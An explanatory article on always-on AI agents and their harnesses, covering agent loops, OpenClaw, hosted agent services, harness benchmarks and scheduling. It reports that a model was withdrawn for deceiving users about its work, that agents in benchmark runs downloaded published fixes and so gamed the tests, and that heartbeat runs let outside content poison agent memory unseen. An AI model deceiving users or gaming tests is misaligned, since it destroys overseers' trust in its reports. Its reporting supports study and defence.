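# Always-on AI agents and agent harnesses: how they work, how fleets of them are run, and what can go wrong

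## What an always-on agent and a harness are, and how they came into use

An always-on agent is software that uses a language model to act on someone's behalf. It stays in service indefinitely and starts work when a message arrives or a timer goes off, without anyone watching each step. The model does the reasoning. More ordinary software around it, called the harness, starts the model, gives it information, carries out the actions specified in its output and keeps records between tasks. Programmers were running such agents on their own computers by the start of 2026. By that autumn, OpenAI and Meta were offering them as finished products.

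Casey Newton, the journalist behind the technology newsletter Platformer, tried OpenAI's version, a "Dot", in September 2026. According to the news summary *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), his Dot turned down a radio request that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also found the office lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents to help fill out a document for an insurance broker.

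When the broker's email arrives at two in the morning, the harness in a typical system receives a notice from the mail service and prepares a text for the language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to continue whatever text it receives. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its maker usually charges by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. It also retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness must include in the text whatever the model needs to know about the broker, the office or last week's correspondence.

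The model acts by writing requests in a fixed format, called tool calls, because it cannot open a file or search a mailbox itself. A tool call might be a request to search the office's documents for the lease. The harness reads it, checks whether the owner allows the action, runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The next tool call may be for a page on the city's website, and the one after that for a budget. The cycle continues until the model writes an answer instead of another request. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. If the job involves running code, say to add up a column of figures, the harness can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks.

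By ten past two the form is mostly complete and a draft reply is waiting for approval. The harness saves a record of what happened and stops calling the model. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) calls a stretch of work like this a "run" and the transcript of messages and tool calls that contains it a "session". When the owner approves the draft at breakfast, a second run can start in the same session.

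### What "always-on" and "long-running" mean

The agent does nothing for the rest of that night. As Anthropic points out, "always-on" describes the user's experience; the agent itself is inactive most of the time and uses no tokens during those periods. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who build on its network, similarly describes an agent that exists continuously but runs intermittently. It spends most of its time waiting, for seconds or minutes while a model responds, or for hours or days while a person decides whether to approve something.

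An always-on agent costs less to run if it can sleep while idle. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time. On conventional servers, the operator pays for 10,000 machines around the clock. If the platform can put idle agents to sleep and restore their stored state on demand, only about 100 are awake at any moment. Cloudflare sells such a platform, and the 1% is its own assumption (an agent that handles a busy support inbox would be awake far more), but savings of this kind are why a company can afford to give every customer an agent.

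Some program still has to keep running to detect the email. On Cloudflare, the platform does this. OpenClaw, the open-source program that made always-on agents popular, has a background process that runs constantly on the owner's computer. So the part that is idle while the agent waits is mainly the model, which costs money every time it processes text.

"Long-running" is a looser term. The engineering essay *Long-running Agents* (2026) separates three things that people mean by it:

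- **A model that stays on a long task.** It has to plan over many dependent steps and recover from a wrong turn ten steps back. This depends mostly on the quality of the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks it by estimating the length of task that a model completes half the time.
- **A process that runs for hours or days.** A coding job or a monitoring service may call the model thousands of times before it ends. Keeping it going is mostly the harness's business.
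- **An identity that outlives any one task.** The agent accumulates memories, learns what its user prefers and remains available when there is nothing to do.

The three often occur together, but an agent can have some without the others. An agent that codes for thirty hours and then shuts down for good has the first two but not the third. A mail assistant that works for two minutes a day over a year has only the third, and a mediocre model could handle every task it faces. Always-on agents are long-running primarily in the third sense. Whether they need the other two depends on what their owners ask of them, and a vendor who advertises a "long-running" agent may be promising any of the three.

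*Long-running Agents* treats Project Vend as the most public early demonstration of the third kind. Anthropic had a Claude model run a small vending business in an office for a month, managing stock, setting prices and talking to suppliers. The first phase failed in informative ways, and a second phase went much better. The essay focuses on the odd lapses of coherence that appear when an agent has to remain the same agent for weeks.

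### Where the harness ends

Writers agree that the harness is separate from the model, but disagree about nearly every other boundary. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, defines the harness broadly, as the runtime infrastructure that stands between the model's output and any outside action, maintains state between calls, limits which actions the model may take, and holds memory and recovery outside the model. This includes login and identity, approval steps, logs and rollback. The definition excludes the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts, and the platform, meaning the commercial channel that delivers the agent.

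*Long-running Agents* reports that Anthropic's engineers use "harness" in a narrower sense when they describe their own hosted service. They divide an agent into a "brain", "hands" and a "session". The brain is the model plus the harness loop that calls it. The hands are the sandboxes where tools run, and the session is the stored log, so both lie outside the harness. Separating the parts this way lets each one crash or change without taking the others down.

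*The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* compares the system to a computer, with the model as the processor, the context window as the working memory, the harness as the operating system, and the agent as the application that runs on top. The agent here is the user's particular logic and is separate from the harness, whereas Liu counts a model inside a harness as the agent. The essay also distinguishes a framework, which supplies parts from which a developer can assemble a loop, from a harness, which comes with a working loop and with prompts, file access and planning built in.

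Much of this is a matter of vocabulary, but the wide sense of "harness" suits always-on agents better. Timers, stored memory and permissions make an agent always-on, and a definition that covers only the loop leaves them out. The wide sense also fits the evidence on performance. WildClawBench, a test that Liu describes, gives agents the same tasks in the same workspaces, and the results change when only the harness is varied. A model's score therefore always depends partly on the software around it.

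### From the first loops to hosted agents

The idea came before products that worked. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists wrote programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop so that it could write its own task list and work through it. These programs attracted a lot of attention but completed little. Liu collects benchmark results from the period that show how far off reliable autonomy was. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and tool use, people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites, people succeeded 78% of the time and the best GPT-4 agent succeeded 14% of the time.

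Developers responded by taking back control. Liu describes the dominant approach of 2023 and 2024 as the agentic workflow, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps and the model fills in some of them. Even a simple workflow could help a lot. GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, in a single attempt. It solved 95.1% when developers wrapped it in a loop that let it revise its work, more than the stronger GPT-4 solved in a single attempt. As models got better at planning and choosing tools between 2024 and 2026, the programmer's job changed from writing the steps to building the harness, meaning the conditions under which the model chooses the steps.

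Agents first proved useful for long jobs in coding. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that a Claude Sonnet model had coded autonomously for more than 30 hours in internal tests, and that one run had produced an 11,000-line Slack-style chat application. Coding agents of that year, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, still mostly started work only when a person gave them a job.

OpenClaw used the same machinery for everyday errands. The program is free, runs on its owner's machine and works with an outside model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's. Its owner talks to it through a messaging app such as Signal, Telegram or Discord. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version on November 24, 2025, as Warelay. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in early January. After Anthropic complained that the name Clawdbot infringed its trademark, Steinberger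 changed it to Moltbot on January 27, 2026. He renamed it OpenClaw three days later because he did not like how Moltbot sounded. Hahnekamp (2026), in *Quantized AI 26/09*, credits OpenClaw with making always-on agents widely known and says background work and scheduling were part of the idea.

OpenClaw spread very fast. Around the time of the January renamings, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, and interest in the two grew together. By March 2, 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy, so these numbers measure curiosity better than daily use. Small businesses and freelancers gave a firmer sign of adoption by using it to find sales leads, as did the Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai by announcing services based on it. The Chinese government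 restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, one of many reactions to how much access the program needs. Steinberger announced in February that he would join OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, with easier installation and shared cloud sessions.

OpenClaw users have to keep a computer on and maintain the harness themselves. Hosted services run the agent on the vendor's machines, so users don't have to do either. Most of the large AI companies introduced a hosted service during 2026.

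Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents in early April. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes it as a ready-made harness, with the infrastructure to run it, for companies that want to build their own agents. *New in Claude Managed Agents*, also from Anthropic, announced that these agents could run on a schedule. Anthropic has two other products for people who don't want to build an agent. Scheduled Tasks in Claude Cowork repeat an office task every hour, day or week, and Routines in Claude Code can also start when another program sends a signal or something changes on GitHub, according to the software firm HatchWorks. Google introduced its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform later in April. *Long-running Agents* describes the platform's runtime as supporting agents that work for days at a time, and gives the example of a week-long sequence of sales messages.

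The consumer products came in September. Meta promoted Muse, a free personal agent that Mark Zuckerberg intends to fund by taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI presented Dots, for paying subscribers, on September 29. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each Dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud and connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins. Its owner can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Hahnekamp writes that its background research in connected apps is read-only and that further actions depend on permissions and approvals. CopilotKit, a maker of developer tools, released an open-source imitation, OpenDots, shortly afterwards.

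ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) adds Google's Gemini Spark, Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot, Amazon Quick and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. It is an AI-generated summary of a blog post by Theodor Dimache, so it is weak evidence for what any one of these products does. Still, it describes the category reasonably well: an always-on agent has its own computing resources and access to the user's accounts, starts work without a prompt and, in some products, can spend money.

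### Why unattended work became practical

An agent that works alone is useful only if it completes enough of its tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the human's.

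In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Thirteen months later, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the figure for Fable 5.2 at its high effort setting was 41.3%.

Much of that rise came at the very end. Anthropic's comparison table lists 17.9% for the preceding Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots. Always-on agents therefore reached the public when the models inside them still failed about four in five freelance projects. They could still sell because tasks such as declining a radio invitation are far smaller than an eleven-hour design commission. Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the index any project that requires interaction with people, so a high score shows that an agent can complete a well-specified job by itself, but is little evidence that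 it can tell when to start one or when to ask.

Costs fell at the same time, and they fell most for long tasks. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than its predecessor, Opus 5, on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. This is only one benchmark and one pair of models, but long tasks should save more because the harness resends the accumulated record to the model on every pass through the loop. Manus, a company that sells an agent, reported about 100 tokens read for each token written, according to figures Liu cites, so re-reading accounts for most of the cost.

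Prompt caching brings that price down. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, explains that the provider saves the internal state the model computed for the beginning of a text. When the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads that state instead of computing it again. For Fable 5.2, a cached token costs $0.20 per million, against $8 for a fresh one. Opus 5.5 has the same cached price, which Anthropic says is 60% lower than that of Opus 5. An agent that sleeps for hours saves less than one that works continuously, because the cache lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at extra cost. After a long sleep, each run has to pay to process everything again.

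Newer models cost less to use because their prices are lower and because they do less work to reach the same result. On a coding test called CursorBench, Martin found that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost, and would have been about 40% cheaper even at the old prices.

Anthropic also attributes the revival of always-on agents to better judgment, saying that recent models understand more reliably what a user wants and when to check in. It gives no figure for this, and the evidence from that autumn is mixed. The day before it presented Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. A false report can be harder to catch from an overnight agent than in a live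 conversation, because the agent's owner may have only the morning's summary to go by.

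## How a harness turns a language model into an agent

The cycle of model calls and tool calls behind the insurance broker's form fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
add the new message or event to the history
repeat:
    context = build_context(history, instructions, memory, skills)
    output  = model(context)
    add output to the history
    if output contains no tool call:
        deliver the text and stop
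    for each tool call in output:
        if the call is malformed or forbidden:
            result = an error message
        else:
            result = run(the call)
        add result to the history
    if the run has reached a limit on time, steps or cost:
        stop
```

### One turn of the loop

These lines leave out most of the engineering. *Agent loop*, OpenClaw's official documentation of its cycle, is a good guide to it.

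In the turn where the agent looks for the office lease, the harness first builds the context. OpenClaw combines a base prompt, a list of available skills (packages of instructions for particular tasks), the owner's instruction files and any settings for this run, then adds the messages so far. It keeps part of the context window free for compaction, which means summarising older material once the history gets too long. Then it calls the model and waits. If a cloud model sends nothing for two minutes, OpenClaw ends the request.

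When the model outputs a tool call, such as a document search, the harness checks the call's arguments against a schema, a formal list of the fields the tool accepts and the type of each. OpenClaw can also make small repairs, such as converting the text "2" to the number 2 where a tool needs a number, but it leaves an identifier such as "00123" unchanged if the schema accepts text there. Plugins can inspect the call before it runs, since the owner may not want even a well-formed call to go ahead. If one plugin blocks the call, no lower-priority plugin can unblock it. If the model hits its output limit halfway through writing a call, OpenClaw never runs the fragment. It lets the complete calls finish and prompts the model to continue from their results.

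The harness then runs the search, trims the result if it is too big and adds it to the history. If a call fails, the result is an error message, and the model can try something else.

A run normally ends when the model writes text without a tool call, but OpenClaw needs several exceptions to this rule. Some OpenAI models attach a signal when they have not finished, and the harness then calls them again. If the model returns nothing in reply to a direct request, the harness retries, and reports an error if the retries fail. If the tools have finished running but the model has written no answer, OpenClaw can call the model once more with the tools switched off, so that it can report the results without repeating the actions.

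Each attempt with a given model also has a time limit, 48 hours by default. If the attempt runs out of time and the owner has configured a backup model, the backup gets another 48 hours. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), which studied the March 2026 version of OpenClaw, described its default as unlimited iteration. A two-day limit is an improvement, but it will catch a process that hangs much more reliably than an agent that keeps doing the wrong thing.

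An always-on agent also has to handle messages that arrive during a run. OpenClaw allows only one run at a time in each session, because two runs writing to the same history could corrupt it. A new message can wait for the current run to end, or, in a mode called "steer", the harness can insert it just before the next model call. Steering does not cancel tool calls that the model has already issued. If the model has just issued calls to send three emails, a correction from the owner will not stop any of them.

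### The agent as a formula

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, reduce the harness to two functions. They write an agent as a pair, A = (M, H), where M is a model with fixed parameters and H is the harness. The harness is itself a pair, H = (φ, ψ). The function φ builds what the model sees, and ψ turns the model's output into an action. Step *t* of the loop then looks like this:

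```
c(t)   = φ( τ(t), ρ )              build the context
y(t)   ~ M( · | c(t) )             generate an output
a(t)   = ψ( y(t), τ(t), ρ )        turn the output into an action
τ(t+1) = τ(t), a(t), o(t+1)        add the action and its result
```

Here τ is the history, which consists of the task, the actions so far and the result of each, and ρ is what persists outside the conversation, which is the agent's memory and installed skills. The sign ~ means that the output is drawn at random, so the same context can lead to different outputs. In ψ the harness may parse, check, change or block the output, or hold it until a person confirms it.

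The model appears in only one of the four lines. It receives information about the world only through φ and acts on the world only through ψ. An action can also change ρ, so a note the agent saves tonight may alter what φ passes to the model a month from now. This feedback matters a great deal for an agent that stays in service, but hardly at all for one that finishes one job and shuts down.

The two functions leave the end of the run implicit. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, makes it explicit with three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out actions and updates the state, and one ends the episode.

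*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the harness more finely. It defines an agent as A = ⟨M, H⟩ = ⟨M, I_obs, C, L, I_act, S, V⟩, where M is the model, H is the harness, and the last six symbols are the harness's runtime components.

| Component | What it does | Example from the broker's form |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface (I_obs) | Converts web pages, screenshots, logs and tool results into something the model can read | Extracts the text of a scanned lease |
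| Context manager (C) | Selects what enters the context, when and in what form | Includes the clause on fire safety and omits the other forty pages |
| Control loop (L) | Orders the steps, including retries, handoffs and stopping | Calls the model again after a failed search |
| Action interface (I_act) | Maps the model's output to operations that software can execute | Turns a tool call into a query to the document store |
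| State and artifact store (S) | Keeps histories, plans, checkpoints and files | Saves the half-finished form |
| Verification and governance (V) | Tests, restricts and repairs the work | Holds the reply to the broker for approval |

M can also be a set of models, in which case the control loop has to choose which one acts at each step. The components depend heavily on one another. For example, a fuller observation gives the model more information but leaves the context manager with more to cut. According to Guo and colleagues, many failures on long tasks are failures of legibility, meaning that the information the model needs is missing, out of date or buried in noise.

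*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts everything except the model itself as harness, including sandboxes, browsers and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. More importantly for always-on agents, the formulas all start from a task that somebody has already supplied, so they omit the part such an agent needs to listen for the next task.

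### OpenClaw: one process on the owner's machine

In OpenClaw, that part is a constantly running background process called the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* explains that the gateway holds all the connections to messaging services. The apps the owner uses to control the agent also connect to it, at an address that by default only programs on the same computer can reach. Once the owner approves them, phones and other computers can join as "nodes" that offer the agent a camera, a screen recording or a location.

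*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces a message through four layers. The access layer receives the message and converts it to a common format. The routing layer checks whether the sender may use the agent and finds the right session. The business layer runs the loop, and the storage layer saves the results on the owner's disk.

Much of an OpenClaw agent's character comes from plain-text files in its working folder. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md describes a persona and its boundaries, USER.md profiles the owner, and TOOLS.md has notes on using particular tools. OpenClaw copies these files into the prompt at the start of each new session, so an owner can change how the agent behaves by editing ordinary English.

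These files guide the model but don't constrain it. According to OpenClaw, a separate tool policy, not TOOLS.md, controls which tools exist. Similarly, the model may not follow a boundary written in SOUL.md. OpenClaw also trims long files and leaves a marker at the cut, so the model may not receive a rule near the end of a very long file unless it opens the file.

Skills add abilities in much the same way. OpenClaw looks for them in several folders, and a skill in the agent's own workspace takes precedence over one that came with the program. Owners can write their own skills or install them from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Li and colleagues counted more than 40,000 entries there as of April 2026.

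Li and colleagues call the whole design a monolithic daemon, meaning one background program that contains the gateway, the control of the model, the tools, the skills and the messaging connections. A single program is easy to install, but its parts share a process and, unless the owner sets up a sandbox, the full rights of the owner's user account.

### Managed Agents: three parts that can fail separately

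According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version of the company's hosted service also kept the session log, the harness loop and the sandbox in a single container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. This let the agent edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design connections between services.

But if the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, an engineer had to get it working again. From outside, a bug in the harness looked the same as a network fault or a failed container. To tell them apart, the engineer had to open a command line inside the container, which often held a customer's data. The harness was also designed to work on files stored alongside it, so a company that wanted the agent to work inside its own private network had to link that network to Anthropic's or run the harness itself.

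Anthropic therefore split the agent into the three parts that the previous section introduced as session, brain and hands, and defined narrow interfaces between them:

- The session is a log to which the harness only ever adds. It records each event with `emitEvent` and can fetch any stretch of the log with `getEvents`.
- The harness runs the loop and keeps nothing that has to survive a crash, because a replacement can pick up from the log.
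- The sandbox is one tool among others. The harness calls `execute` with a name and an input, and gets text back.

If a sandbox stops working, the harness reports this to the model as a failed tool call. If the model tries again, the service builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe. The harness uses the same interface for everything it connects to, so one agent can use several sandboxes, including some on a customer's own network. Separating the harness from the sandbox also lets Anthropic keep passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox, and replace the harness when better models make parts of it unnecessary.

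The log is also separate from the context window. When a harness compacts a conversation, it may drop details that later steps need, but it can recover them by reading the original events in the full log.

The separation also made the agents respond sooner. In the old design, the model could not start responding until the session's container had started, copied the code and loaded pending events, even if the session never used the sandbox. In the new design, the model starts as soon as the service has read the log, and a container starts only when a tool call needs it. Anthropic found that the median time from accepting work to the first token of the response fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. It does not give the times in seconds. Sessions that need a sandbox still have to wait for one, but that wait now comes after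 the first token and is not included in these figures.

The better design depends on who runs it. An OpenClaw owner has one gateway, and the operating system can restart it after a crash. Anthropic runs agents for many customers at once, so its engineers can't look after each container by hand.

### How much the harness adds to performance

The harness controls everything a model reads and does, so the choice of harness should affect results a great deal, and public leaderboards seem to support this. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues found 20 models that appeared with at least three harnesses each. The median gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses was 13.6 percentage points. On WebArena, the test on realistic websites, GPT-4o scored 13.1% in a model-only baseline and 54.6% with a specialised harness called WebOperator.

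*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticizes papers for presenting gains of two to four points as real advances in models, when changing the harness can move a score by more than ten points.

Leaderboard entries are poor evidence for the size of the effect, though, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Different teams submitted them, using different prompts, software versions and budgets. Scores also vary from run to run, so there would be some gap between the best and worst of several entries even if the harnesses were equally good. A proper test has to hold the model and tasks fixed and change only the harness.

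*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven general-purpose harnesses, including OpenClaw. The tasks were 350 GitHub issues, mostly bugs, from 43 projects in eight programming languages. Every harness got the same prompt, an hour per task and no internet access except to the model. An issue counted as solved if the changed code passed the project's own tests. The table gives the results for five of the harnesses with two models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6-flash.

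| Harness | Solved with GLM 5.1 | Solved with Qwen 3.6-flash | Total cost with GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | $389 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | $338 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | $391 |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | $525 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | $86 |

The choice of harness made more difference to the weaker model, Qwen. Hermes Agent outscored GenericAgent by 10 points with GLM and by 24 with Qwen. But with GLM, GenericAgent cost only about 39 cents per solved issue, compared with $1.52 for Hermes Agent.

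The main weakness of the comparison is that results depend on the adapter, the code that connects each harness to the test. With GLM 5.1, 19.3% of issues counted as solved using a bare adapter, compared with 71.2% using the full one. Most of the difference came from how the patches were packaged, since the test software could not apply 69.1% of those that came through the bare adapter. Zheng and colleagues used full adapters for the main comparison, but a gap of a few points between two harnesses could still come from differences in the quality of their adapters.

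A difference in scores between harnesses could also come from chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite ten runs of one unchanged setup whose scores differed by up to six points. They therefore included repeated runs in their own comparison, to test whether changing the harness altered the results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The first two are full products with file tools, long prompts and automatic compaction. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line.

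The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems. At the median, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness led consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between pairs of harnesses, they could rule out a difference of more than five points.

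Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. A harness's result with one model is therefore a poor guide to its result with another. The difference in cost between harnesses also varied by model. For some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much.

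The tests had to be isolated from the internet because, in early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han threw those runs out. With only 45 tasks, the experiment had at best about an even chance of detecting a gap of a dozen points, and the three harnesses did not all have the same time limit. The tasks included some spreadsheet editing and data analysis as well as coding, but each started fresh and ended within one run, so they did not test most of what a harness does for an always-on agent, such as remembering last month's correspondence.

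The two studies conflict less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Five of Zheng and colleagues' seven harnesses scored within 4.4 points of each other with GLM 5.1, and much of the overall spread came from GenericAgent. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested seven harnesses on a broader mix of work, has a similar pattern. The gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points for nine of its models, but 39.2 points for a Qwen model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, six harnesses scored between 69.8 and 73.1, and Nanobot scored 66.5. Most likely, a model needs a competent harness, several now exist, and switching between them usually gains little unless the model and the harness work poorly together.

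Average scores may also hide a harness's effect on consistency. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models in different harnesses on 36 AI research and development tasks, with three attempts at each. The harness made little difference to the best of the three attempts, changing scores by at most 0.035. It affected the average attempt more, and Kimi-K2.7-Code's average was 0.055 higher in its maker's own harness than in Claude Code. The average is the better guide for unattended work, because an agent that sends an email overnight gets only one attempt.

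## How an agent wakes, waits and recovers from crashes

An overnight run needs something to start it and a way to continue if the machine fails halfway. Anthropic lists five parts that an always-on agent needs around its loop: an event inbox that collects events such as incoming emails, timers that wake the agent at set times, memory that carries information from one run to the next, permissions that limit what the agent may do, and an outbox that gets its results to people. The inbox, timers and outbox determine whether work starts on time, survives a crash and reaches someone.

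### The event inbox

When the insurance broker's email arrives, the mail service can notify the agent with a webhook, a message that one program sends to another's web address when something happens. Anthropic points out that if the webhook starts the agent directly, two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can erase an event before anything has handled it.

Schedules can cause competing runs too. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of an agent that starts every hour. Its nine o'clock run takes 90 minutes because an outside service is slow, so a second copy starts at ten while the first is still running, reads the same records and makes its own decisions. If the job is billing, customers get duplicate invoices.

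An inbox is a stored list of events that sits between the event sources and the agent. In Anthropic's simplest version, a handler at a web address writes each event to a database table, and a background program called a worker reads the table and starts the runs. If one worker takes the events in turn, the runs can't overlap. An operator with several workers needs a lock that only one of them can hold at a time. The site tianpan.co recommends that the worker holding the lock check whether an earlier run has already done the job, and record completion before releasing the lock.

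The handler has to save the event before it confirms receipt to the mail service. If it confirmed first and then crashed, the mail service wouldn't send the event again. If the handler crashes after saving but before confirming, the mail service resends the event and the table ends up with two copies. The inbox therefore has to remove duplicates, which it can do by comparing the identifiers that come with the events. Cloudflare's *Long-running Agents* describes a built-in version of this, in which the agent accepts a job under a key and a repeated webhook with the same key doesn't start the job again.

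A worker can also crash after it has taken an event. The usual remedy is a lease, which lets the worker claim the event for a few minutes at a time. If it stops renewing the claim, another worker takes over. The essay *your agent framework is a chatbot* describes this kind of arrangement as the ordinary queue-and-worker pattern of any background job system, and traces its underlying ideas back about forty years.

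*Autonomous agents that sleep*, a post on a personal blog, takes the separation further. A small conventional program called the controller runs all the time and stores everything that must persist, such as which proposed code changes are still open. For each event, it starts the agent for a single turn, collects a one-line status and lets the agent exit.

### Timers and long waits

A timer kept in a program's memory vanishes when the program stops. Cloudflare's platform, for example, unloads an idle agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds, so a reminder for tomorrow morning has to be stored in a database, and the platform has to wake the agent when the reminder is due. If an agent schedules its nine o'clock check every time it starts, it will accumulate duplicates. Cloudflare has a setting that prevents this by creating the schedule only once.

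Timers also let an agent wait for an outside service without staying awake. In Cloudflare's example, an agent that manages a software project starts a test that takes 20 minutes, gives the test service a web address to call when the test ends, saves the job number and goes to sleep. If a service can't call back, the agent sets a timer and checks for the result itself, first after a minute and then at growing intervals of up to ten minutes. In both cases, it needs the saved job number to match the result to the right task.

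The agent's computer can sleep as well. In *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day*, Baeke (2026) describes building personal assistants on Microsoft's Azure cloud. He didn't want to pay for a machine that ran around the clock but was mostly idle. Starting a fresh machine for every request would have been cheap, but the assistant would have lost its installed tools and half-finished spreadsheets each time. He chose small virtual machines that the platform can suspend, saving a snapshot of the disk and optionally of the memory. Each assistant runs for a few minutes a day, and its files are intact when it wakes.

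### Events, heartbeats and continuous thinking

Events and schedules suit predictable work. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a schedule starts a new session each time it fires, and the Japanese company Rakuten uses this to turn spreadsheets into weekly and monthly reports. But someone has to anticipate every reason the agent might need to wake. If the broker never replies, no event arrives, and the agent won't follow up unless it set a timer when it sent the form.

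OpenClaw uses a heartbeat, which wakes the agent at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. According to the official documentation, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the interval is 30 minutes by default, or an hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login. At each heartbeat, the gateway sends the model a prompt as a user message. The default prompt refers the model to a short note of things to watch, if there is one, and instructs it not to revive tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word, which the gateway discards, so the owner sees nothing. Otherwise, the owner gets a direct message.

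If the agent is already busy, OpenClaw skips a routine heartbeat and waits for the next one. If the wake carries an event, such as the end of a background command, OpenClaw tries again later. OpenClaw normally limits a routine heartbeat run to ten minutes, compared with 48 hours for ordinary work.

The heartbeat runs in the owner's main chat session unless the owner changes the setting. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined this design in the January 2026 version. The chat window hid the heartbeat's prompts and tool calls, but whatever the agent read during a heartbeat entered the same context as the owner's messages. Sharing the context lets the agent connect an overnight email with yesterday's conversation, but it also lets false information from outside reach the agent's memory without the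 owner seeing it.

Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the same trade-off in Hermes Agent. Its heartbeat continues the current conversation with its full history, while each scheduled job starts in a fresh, isolated session. OpenClaw has also moved towards schedules for routine work. In the version that Zhang and colleagues studied, owners listed the agent's periodic tasks in a heartbeat file. The current documentation says to create a separate scheduled job for each recurring check, such as a mailbox review.

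Heartbeats are slower than events. If the agent wakes every 30 minutes, an email waits 15 minutes on average before the agent looks at it, so a heartbeat is best for changes that no service sends an event for.

*Headlong* (2026), an experimental open-source harness that the Laude Institute developed with MIT and released in August, does away with the waiting. Its loop repeatedly prompts the model to choose its next thought in light of its past thoughts. A thought can be inner monologue or can trigger an action. When somebody writes to the agent, the harness adds the message to the stream of thoughts as another observation, and the model may answer at once, later or never. The mechanism resembles a heartbeat because each run ends by scheduling the next, but the model gets no fixed checklist of what to look at when it wakes.

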